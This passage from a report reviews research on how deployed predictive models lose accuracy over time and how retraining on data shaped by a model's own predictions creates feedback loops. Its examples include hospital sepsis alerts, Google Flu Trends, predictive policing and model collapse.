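Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined four common types of model with 32 datasets. The data covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They simulated deployment 20,000 times, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it on data from a randomly chosen later date. For a model that is dT days old, they calculated

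E<sub>rel</sub>(dT) = MSE(t<sub>0</sub> + dT) / MSE(t<sub>0</sub>)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, and t<sub>0</sub> is the time of training. A ratio of 2 means the MSE has doubled.

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state how large or lasting an increase in error had to be to count as degradation, and it gives no average loss. Airports and stocks also account for 26 of the 32 datasets, so the result mostly describes flight delays and share prices.

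Individual results differ widely. On one dataset, a simple linear model stayed accurate for several years, while a neural network worked well for about a year and deteriorated sharply after that. In other cases, the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew, a change that an average would not show.

The expected error of a fixed model changes only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes, so Vela and colleagues go too far in concluding that the ageing of models is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. They deliberately chose datasets in which the predicted quantity never changed abruptly, but a quantity can look stable while its relation to the inputs changes. For example, the errors in predicting flight delays and waiting times rose and fell once a year, although the raw data showed no seasonal pattern. The study does show that the same change in the data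 can ruin one model and barely affect another.

### The Wild-Time benchmark

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled dated images, hospital records and texts into a standard test called *Wild-Time*. They trained models on the earlier years, then compared the models' scores on unseen cases from those years with their scores on cases from later years. The table shows the results of ordinary training. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where the score is the AUC multiplied by 100.

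| Task | Period of the data | Score in training years | Score in later years | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a pupil in a yearbook portrait | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Subject of a scientific paper, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |
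| Land use in a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |

The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six losses in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores.

Yao and colleagues chose only tasks on which performance dropped substantially, so their benchmark can't show how common such losses are. They left out a rainfall task on which accuracy hardly dropped. A model trained on data up to April 2019 classified rainfall in the following four months with 46.1% accuracy, and adding data from those months to its training raised its accuracy only to 47.6%. They also compared 13 training methods, several designed to cope with changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

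### Fast and slow decay

Holzinger and Colletti's 2026 comparison covers more types of model. They trained each model on all data up to a given date, tested it on every later period, and repeated this for many dates. On the yearbook portraits, convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in an image, were about 93% accurate in the training period and 79% later. The accuracy of the smallest plain network, which has no such built-in structure, fell only from 69% to 62%.

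Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to what the models learn. The convolutional networks relied mainly on details around the eyes, which distinguished the sexes well in the training years but changed with fashion and image quality. The plain networks used the whole picture and depended less on any one detail.

A model that decays slowly can still be the worse choice. The convolutional networks lost twice as much accuracy but were still 17 points ahead on later portraits, and their lead disappeared only on the most distant years. The results were similar for models that predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, measured by a squared error that gives each rating equal weight. The error of the fastest-decaying networks rose by up to 0.128, to about 0.82. The steadiest model in the study used a pretrained language model that the researchers left unchanged. Its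 error rose by only 0.043, but models of this kind had errors between 0.81 and 1.02 before any decay.

For scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, most models lost only about 3 points of AUC from a starting 97 to 98. The task was easier than Wild-Time's because it had seven subjects instead of 172 and included abstracts as well as titles. The models also used the output of a language model that had already learned the vocabulary of later years. Even a model trained only on papers up to 2005 therefore drew indirectly on some later text, which makes the decay look smaller than it would have been at the time.

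Data go out of date fastest when they depend on human habits, such as hairstyles, medical treatment and record-keeping. Physical relationships are more stable. Some of the weather models that Vela and colleagues tested kept their accuracy for several years. The rainfall data are weak evidence of this stability because they cover less than a year.

A model can lose accuracy when its inputs change, even if the laws of nature behind its predictions don't. Yao and colleagues also tested a model that predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to its target. The chemistry doesn't change, but researchers keep studying new kinds of compounds and targets. For 2017 to 2020, the correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.36 for a model trained on the previous four years and 0.72 for one whose training data included the later years. They left this task out of the benchmark too, because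 the drop was sudden rather than gradual.

Measured accuracy loss also depends on how long after training a model is tested, so a loss figure means little without the time span. Wild-Time tested the ordinary model on yearbook portraits from up to four decades after its training period, and the model lost 18.5 points. Iovine and colleagues trained models at many points in the same series and tested each on the years that followed. Their ordinary model lost 2.9 points on average.

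### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used how often people made certain web searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. It performed very well at first, but in 2013 it estimated about twice the true level. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) note in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that it had also missed the 2009 swine flu epidemic.

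*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google Flu Trends' search-based estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. It also compared them with a simple projection from figures that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected from doctors and published about two weeks late. The projection had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data were still useful, but only alongside the doctors' reports.

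Only part of Google Flu Trends' failure was decay over time. Google had selected its search terms from about 50 million candidates by matching them to just 1,152 data points. Some terms matched by coincidence, because people searched for them in winter, when flu is also common. This weakness existed from the start and became visible when flu arrived outside its usual season. Lazer and colleagues also suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had altered what people typed.

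Flu Trends was not a pure AI service either, because people maintained it. Google's engineers revised the model after the swine flu epidemic, but it still made large overestimates later.

### The sepsis model

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It switched off the alerts in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues explain in a letter that the model was raising false alarms because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This report calls such a change concept drift. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision, but the letter gives no accuracy figures.

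*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the same model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The table compares the week starting three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the week starting three weeks after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
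| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so relatively healthy patients stayed away. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced 953 alerts, and the share would have risen only to 14%. The absence of healthier patients can therefore explain less than half of the rise. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, false alarms, or both.

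Wong and colleagues' case shows that a change in the world can quickly make a service unusable, but they did not measure how much accuracy was lost. The service was also a hybrid of AI and human work, since nurses reported the excess alerts and the hospital paused them within four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

A model can produce frequent false alarms without having decayed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the second version of Epic's model in 227,091 hospital stays. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, but few patients with an alert had sepsis, so most alerts were still burdensome for staff. The difference in AUC between health systems was as large as many of the losses over time that other studies have found.

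### Zillow's home buying

Zillow, a US property website, began buying and reselling homes in 2018, using algorithms to help set its offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

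Others blamed Zillow's management. Press reports described an internal drive to catch up with a rival, Opendoor, by buying more homes. A shareholder lawsuit alleges that Zillow offered more than the algorithm's prices to win more sellers. If so, managers made the offers worse by overriding the model. Opendoor kept buying homes in the same market, which suggests that the business was possible in 2021, although Opendoor lost more than $1 billion the following year.

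The $304 million is the gap between what Zillow paid and what it expected to receive. Either a bad forecast or a deliberately generous offer would widen that gap, so the figure doesn't settle the dispute. Zillow is therefore a poor example of model decay, even though the market did change quickly.

### Hospital models under observation

Hospital studies show more clearly what a loss of accuracy means in practice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* trained a sepsis model on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 new patients, about 11 would have sepsis. Compared with its performance in the training years, the model would miss one more of these 11 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

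The choice of measure can determine whether a loss appears. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* used data from 2016 and 2017 to train a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed, then tested it on the following six years. Its AUC rose from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily error in the number of beds needed also rose, from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 figure comes from the model's own training data, on which the predicted total should nearly match the real one, so the comparison exaggerates the change. Even so, a manager who watched only the AUC would have missed the decline in the bed forecasts.

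A model's AUC can hold steady while its predicted probabilities become less accurate, because AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks cases. Suppose patients with a 10% chance of admission get a prediction of 20%, and those with a 20% chance get 40%. The model ranks the patients correctly but predicts twice as many admissions as will occur. It has lost calibration, which is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Lenders face the same problem because they use the probability of default to set prices. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns them not to treat a stable ranking as proof that a model is safe to use.

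*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in live clinical use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained them or changed their decision thresholds during the study. All four diverged from the performance measured before deployment, and calibration often declined before ranking did. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. This supports the idea that a service can deteriorate because staff record data differently, even if the patients stay much the same. But a study of four systems in one organisation can't establish how often this happens.

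An overall score can also hide a large loss for some patients. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. One of these changes also lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. But the study's monitor detected no shift when two hospitals replaced another blood test with a more sensitive version.

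The same study reports that updating the model raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. That is hard to reconcile with its scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses, so the 0.44 may be a misprint.

### When later data are harder

Suppose two services each drop from 90% to 72% accuracy over five years. Their owners train new models on current data to find out why.

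| | Old model at launch | Old model now | New model now | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 90% | 72% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Service B | 90% | 72% | 74% | 0.97 |

Service A's model is out of date, and replacing it would recover all 18 points. Replacing service B's model would recover only 2 points, because the service's cases have become harder. The last column shows Iovine and colleagues' ratio from the previous section. They argue that researchers often mistake cases like service B for cases like service A. In the yearbook data, for example, portraits of male and female pupils became more alike over the decades.

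The ratio can make an old model look better than it is. Guessing would be right about half the time on the yearbook task, so only accuracy above 50% reflects skill. Around 1970, the old model's accuracy was 77% and a new model's was about 86%, a ratio of 0.9. But the two models were 27 and 36 points above guessing, a ratio of 0.75. A new model may also score badly because it has too little data, not because the cases are hard, and the yearbook collection has only about 400 portraits per year.

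Yao and colleagues had studied the same question differently, by training models on data from all years and measuring how much of the lost performance this recovered on the later cases.

| Task | Points lost | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 18.5 | 15.1 |
| Death in hospital | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| Return to hospital | 11.7 | −4.2 |
| News headlines | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Scientific papers | 7.8 | 6.2 |
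| Satellite images | 4.0 | 3.7 |

In five of the six tasks, training on all years recovered roughly 80% or more of the loss, so little of the loss is due to harder data. For the portraits, however, Iovine and colleagues attribute much of the drop around 1970 to harder data. The findings may differ because the two tests cover different years and train the comparison model on different amounts of data. The recovery would also be overstated if the training data included any of the later cases used for testing.

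Yao and colleagues conclude that difficulty did not cause the losses, but their hospital readmission result doesn't fit that conclusion. Adding later data made the readmission model worse, so the old model's age can't easily explain its lower score.

A model's measured accuracy can also fall because the test includes different kinds of people. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest fall in AUC when researchers tested a model that predicts deaths after surgery on new patients. The original data included outpatients, who usually have minor operations, while the new test covered inpatients. Ranking patients by risk is harder when the safest ones are missing, so the AUC could have fallen even if the model still worked as well for inpatients as before.

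Later data can also be easier to predict, so a model's score can improve even as it falls behind a retrained version. The hospital admission model's AUC rose to 0.875 without any updates, but a version retrained every six months reached 0.893.

### The missing comparison with people

Almost none of this research compares models with people facing the same change. Vela, Yao, Iovine, Subasri and their colleagues, like Holzinger and Colletti, compare models with their own past performance or with other models. None of them measured how well people handled the same later cases. Of the three real deployments, only Flu Trends has a similar comparison, and it was with a statistical projection from doctors' reports rather than people's own forecasts.

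Without figures for doctors' accuracy, we cannot tell whether a model whose score for predicting deaths has fallen from 91 to 73 is now worse than the doctors on the ward or still better. Doctors also had to adjust in April 2020, when many of their patients had a disease they had never treated before, and Wong and colleagues did not measure how accurately doctors recognised sepsis that month.

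## What happens when a service learns from data it has changed?

A service's predictions can change the data it later learns from. A lender's risk scores affect who gets a loan and at what interest rate, and a hospital's alerts affect who gets treated. Retraining on the resulting data can make a model worse, because the data partly reflect what the previous model did. Researchers have mostly studied these feedback loops with mathematics and simulations, and rarely in live services.

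### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard theory. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank may charge a customer a high interest rate because a model predicts default, and the high rate then makes default more likely.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using that model. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

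θ<sub>t+1</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ<sub>t</sub>)

Here z is a case with its outcome, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about it. The main theorem depends on three numbers:

- **ε**, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
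- **β**, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- **γ**, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss. With a high γ, the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining settles on the same model from any starting point. They call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

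Suppose a shop uses a service to forecast weekly sales of a jacket, and gives the jacket more display space when the forecast is higher. Sales are 10 plus ε for each jacket in the forecast, and the service uses each week's sales as its next forecast:

new estimate = 10 + ε × old estimate

If the loss is the squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is simply ε < 1.

| Week | Estimate with ε = 0.5 | Estimate with ε = 1.2 |
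|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| Long run | 20 | Grows without limit |

With ε = 0.5, the estimate settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If ε is 1.2 instead, each increase in the forecast raises sales by a larger amount, so the estimate keeps growing until the shop runs out of jackets or customers.

Updating more cautiously doesn't solve this. If the service moves its estimate only a tenth of the way towards the latest sales each week, the estimate still grows by 2% plus one jacket a week. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves, for an example of the same form, that such updates don't settle at any step size.

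Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, that the basic theory assumes a given model always produces the same data, whatever models came before it. Real fraudsters, however, learn from earlier models. The basic theory also leaves out changes unrelated to the service, so it describes feedback loops separately from the drift in earlier sections.

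### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Much of the research is about when retraining leads to a stable model, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. But stability only means that retraining the model again would not change it.

Suppose 10% of a bank's customers default at the normal interest rate and 20% default at a higher one. If the model predicts 20%, the bank charges the higher rate and 20% default. If it predicts 10%, the bank charges the normal rate and 10% default. Both predictions are accurate, so retraining would preserve either one. A bank that starts with the 20% prediction will never learn that half of those defaults were avoidable. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) address the medical version of this problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

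The bank has two stable models, one better than the other. A loop with only one stable model can be worse, because that model may be the worst possible. Suppose a service sets an advertising budget, and profit is popularity × budget − ½ × budget². For any fixed popularity, the most profitable budget equals the popularity. But popularity depends on advertising and is always 0.75 times the current budget.

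| Round | Budget | Popularity | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Long run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each round, the service chooses the best budget for the popularity it has just measured, and profit falls. It settles at a budget of zero, which earns less than any other budget. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining reliably settles. In the example, β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75.

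Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model and the best model differ by at most 2L<sub>z</sub>ε/γ, where L<sub>z</sub> limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. A service that barely affects its data will therefore settle close to the best model.

### Self-confirming and self-defeating loops

In a self-confirming loop, a prediction makes itself more accurate, as with the bank's high interest rate and the shop's larger display. A self-defeating loop makes the prediction less accurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation service that sends drivers leaving a concert down a quiet road, which then becomes congested.

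Self-defeating loops tend to swing back and forth. Suppose drivers avoid a road with a bad forecast, so the delay is 30 minutes minus 1.2 minutes for every minute of delay in the forecast. If the service uses each day's delay as the next forecast, its forecasts run 10, 18, 8.4, 19.9, 6.1 and so on, with the swings getting wider. Cautious updating helps here, unlike in the shop. If the service averages its old forecast with the latest delay, the forecasts run 10, 14, 13.6 and then settle at about 13.6.

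The owner of a service may want its predictions to be self-defeating. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 pupils who would drop out without help, and the help keeps 60 of them in school. Those 60 predictions will then count as false alarms, and the model's measured accuracy will fall sharply even though the service has succeeded. A fall in measured accuracy is therefore poor evidence of underperformance when people or machines act on the predictions.

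### When treatment hides the risk

Retraining can turn this kind of success into a failure. Suppose a hospital service recommends treatment for any kind of patient whose predicted risk of serious harm is above 20%. One kind of patient has a risk of 40% without treatment and 10% with it. The service retrains after each period on that period's data, and its inputs don't include whether the patient received treatment.

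| Period | Predicted risk | Treatment | Patients harmed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the service | None | No | 40 |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10 |

In period 2, the model correctly estimates these patients' recent risk at 10%, but the risk was that low only because they received treatment. The service stops flagging them, so the harm returns. The patients, their disease and the treatment do not change.

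Training on all the data since the start only slows the cycle. The average risk in the records is 25% after period 1 and 20% after period 2, so the service stops flagging these patients in period 3. In the long run, it leaves them untreated in one period out of three. On average, 20 in 100 patients suffer harm, twice as many as if the service had never retrained.

Adding treatment as an input fixes the immediate problem, because the model can then estimate the risk with and without treatment. But if every such patient now receives treatment, the service gets no new data about the risk without treatment. The 40% figure will gradually go out of date, and the service can't update it.

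### Simulations of retrained hospital models

Two groups have simulated such loops using real hospital records. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used records of 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death, to study a self-confirming loop. They assumed that when a model wrongly predicts death and the doctor trusts it, the patient receives only palliative care and dies, which makes the prediction look correct in the record.

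When the simulated doctors trusted every prediction, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of survivors after each update. A model updated yearly did much better than one trained only on the first two years when there was no feedback loop, but did worse when there was one. In one test, the AUC stayed flat while false alarms rose, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order.

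These results rest on the extreme assumption that every survivor the model wrongly flags is recorded as a death. In many of the simulations, the model initially flagged 20% of survivors. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway, the model would wrongly flag 180 of the 900 survivors, and the simulation would record all 180 as deaths. Adam and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case analysis.

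The advice on retraining also changes when there is a feedback loop. Updating on only the most recent data helps a model follow drift, but with a loop it caused some of the fastest growth in false alarms. Including all the earlier data slowed that growth, because the model had not influenced most of the old records.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the opposite loop, in which correct predictions lead to treatment that prevents deaths. They used records of about 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one simulation, they divided intensive care records into ten periods and retrained a model after each. They set the model to catch 90% of deaths and assumed that acting on its warnings prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted.

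After one retraining, specificity (the share of survivors the model doesn't flag) fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model would flag 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the treatment example.

Some of this drop may come from another assumption in the simulation, that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff neglected them. If 100 out of 1,000 patients would die without the model, using it would prevent four or five deaths and cause about four. Those four are hard to predict, so a model that must still catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more people to include them.

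A model can also affect the data that another model learns from. Vaid and colleagues simulated a service that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings prevented harm, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, although its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

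Neither study examined a live hospital service, and both compared models with other models rather than with doctors. They show that retraining can do harm under certain assumptions, but not how often it does.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Sometimes a service's decision determines whether an outcome exists. A lender learns whether a loan defaults only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Unlike a label delay, it doesn't resolve with time.

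When a service's decisions determine which outcomes it observes, a problem known as selective labels, retraining corrects some errors but not others. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. If the model predicts 5% for a group whose true risk is 15%, the lender grants the loans, sees more defaults than expected, and corrects the estimate when it retrains the model. If the model instead predicts 15% for a group whose true risk is 5%, the lender rejects everyone in the group and never observes whether they would have repaid, so the error can last indefinitely. The error also won't show up in the lender's measured accuracy, which covers only the loans it granted.

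People who make these decisions have the same problem. A loan officer who rejects every applicant from a certain trade never finds out whether they would have repaid. But officers with different habits will approve some applicants whom others would reject, so together they have a wider range of outcomes to learn from than a single model with a fixed threshold.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing services use past incidents to suggest where police should patrol. Police find more crime where they look for it, so these services have both selective labels and a self-confirming loop.

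Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in *To predict and serve?* (2016) by comparing Oakland's 2010 drug arrests with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum notes in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), an article for the research group HRDAG.

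Lum and Isaac then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold such services, to the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. That result reflects bias in the original records, not a feedback loop. To simulate a loop, they added 20% to recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city steadily widened.

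Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows whether the incident was in area A or area B. Every day, the police draw a ball to decide which area to visit, then put it back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The area with more balls therefore gets more visits, which lead to still more balls of its colour.

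If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the share of visits that go to B eventually approaches 100%. A fair allocation would give B about 52%. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, but it can take extremely long, because the ratio of B's records to A's grows only as the eleventh root of B's records. Leaving aside early luck, B's records would have to grow about 31-billion-fold for its share of visits to rise from 50% to 90%.

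The process is much faster if the service deletes old incidents, as real ones do. In another simulation, Ensign and colleagues deleted each recorded incident with a probability of 1% per round and compared the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, one district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it received practically all of them. Giving half the weight to crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it.

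These studies were simulations based on drug crime. The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac's study didn't involve actual PredPol predictions. PredPol told Mic (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively.

The best evidence from live use comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses arrests on 510 test days. Each day, officers received one of two maps, chosen at random, showing 20 small areas to patrol. An algorithm had produced one map and the division's crime analyst the other. Officers didn't know which they had.

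The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analysts' maps. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. This is double the crime prevention, according to the paper's introduction, but by the paper's own analysis the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. There was also no sign that it did worse. The trial is still useful because it compared AI with people at the same time and place, which most studies of model decay don't do. PredPol's founders did the research, according to The Markup, so they had an interest in the result.

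The trial did not test the loop that Lum and Isaac described, because the algorithm learned from burglaries and vehicle crimes, mostly reported by victims, not from arrests. Arrests in the algorithm's target areas were about twice as high as in the analysts', roughly in line with the higher crime there. If the service had learned from arrests, the extra arrests would have strengthened its predictions for the same places. Learning from reported crime can instead produce a self-defeating loop, as in Baier and colleagues' policing example.

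### Recommendations and generated text

Recommendation services have a similar loop. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes how recommending items similar to a user's past choices reinforces the user's existing preferences. Chaney and colleagues (2018) simulated recommenders that learn from choices their own recommendations have influenced. The simulated users' behaviour became more alike, but the recommendations didn't become more useful to them.

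The urn model shows how such a service can create a hit by accident. Suppose two songs are equally good and each has one play. The service recommends them in proportion to their past plays, and every recommendation leads to a play. The first song's eventual share is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%, so there is a 50% chance that one of the songs will end up with more than three quarters of the plays. The play counts would then look like strong evidence that listeners prefer that song, even though they don't.

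Models that generate text or images can also learn from their own output, or that of earlier models, once it appears online. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. The models first lost rare material and later most of their variety, a decline the researchers called model collapse. After nine generations, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits.

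Rare material disappears first because of chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare subject, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents generated by the previous one and reproduces their subjects in the same proportions. There is an 84% chance that the subject will be gone by the tenth training set, and once gone it can't return. The problem of infrequent inputs therefore gets worse with every generation, while performance on common subjects may look fine.

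The experiment replaced the original data in each generation, which developers don't have to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoided collapse when generated data was added to the original human data. They argue that accumulating data is also more realistic, since people don't delete the existing web every year. In the example, the rare documents would stay in every training set. Kolt and colleagues add that synthetic data can degrade models in some circumstances but was central to the development of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. The collapse experiments therefore show that careless training can degrade models, but not that live models have been getting worse.

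### Remedies with and without people

Several remedies need no staff. Ensign and colleagues corrected the policing loop by discarding incidents in proportion to how often police visit an area. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, police will discover nine times as many incidents in A even when crime rates are equal. Discarding 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's leaves equal numbers. In the simulations, this brought the allocations close to the correct shares. The method works only if both areas get some visits and police are equally likely to find a crime in each. Ensign and colleagues warn that real crime data may not meet the second condition.

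A lender can obtain the missing outcomes by approving some of the applicants it would normally reject, chosen at random. If the lender in the earlier example receives 10,000 applications from the group it rejects, it could approve a random 1% of them. With a true default rate of 5%, about five of those 100 loans would default. If the model's figure of 15% were right, the chance of five or fewer defaults would be less than 0.2%. When retraining, the service would count each of these loans 100 times, because each represents 100 applicants. A program can do all of this, but someone has to accept the losses if the model turns out to be right.

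A held-out group serves the same purpose for treatments. The service makes predictions for a few randomly chosen cases but doesn't act on them, so their outcomes show what would happen without its intervention. This does little harm with a shop display, but in the earlier treatment example, withholding treatment from 1% of 10,000 high-risk patients would harm 30 more people. Adam and colleagues also doubt that hospitals would accept random decisions, because doctors might stop trusting a model that treats similar patients differently.

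A service can also remove suspect cases from its training data. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the best practical method was to discard every new case in which the model had predicted death. This worked almost as well as discarding only the cases the loop had corrupted. Vaid and colleagues tried excluding patients whose care a prediction had changed, and also tried adding a record of the change as an input. After retraining, these methods largely restored one measure of accuracy but not specificity. When interventions were highly effective, the methods made no noticeable difference to the later model for predicting death.

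Both methods from Vaid and colleagues require a record of which predictions changed a patient's care. A pure AI service can log this automatically, because all its outputs take effect. In a hybrid service, staff follow some predictions and ignore others, so someone has to record what they did, which makes the loop harder to correct in this respect. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking affected patients promptly.

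People can weaken a feedback loop by not following every prediction. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, false alarms grew more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. For one type of model, they also grew more slowly when doctors trusted the model less as its false alarms rose. This did not work for another type because retraining had raised its threshold for predicting death. That model gave fewer false alarms on the old data that the simulated doctors used to judge it, so they trusted it more.

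People can also supply labels that don't depend on the service's decisions, as the health survey did for drug use in Oakland. But Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that some people paid to label training data pass the work to AI models, which brings the models' errors back into the data.

None of these methods guarantees that a service will find the best model instead of a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking whether a model is stable requires data only from using that model, whereas finding the best one requires knowing how the world would respond to all the others. The bank could try lower interest rates on a random sample of customers and discover that they halve its defaults. A service can run that experiment without staff only if its owner has allowed it to vary the rates.

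## Do general-purpose models escape the problem?

The services in earlier sections mostly rely on models trained for one task. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, learns from a wide range of text and images and performs the task described in its prompt, the text it receives with each request. As part of an agent, it can also use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Such models can handle many inputs that are new to a service and can follow a new rule without retraining, so they avoid some limits of narrow models. But they still need information about what has changed, and they often fail to look for it or use it.

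### Broad training

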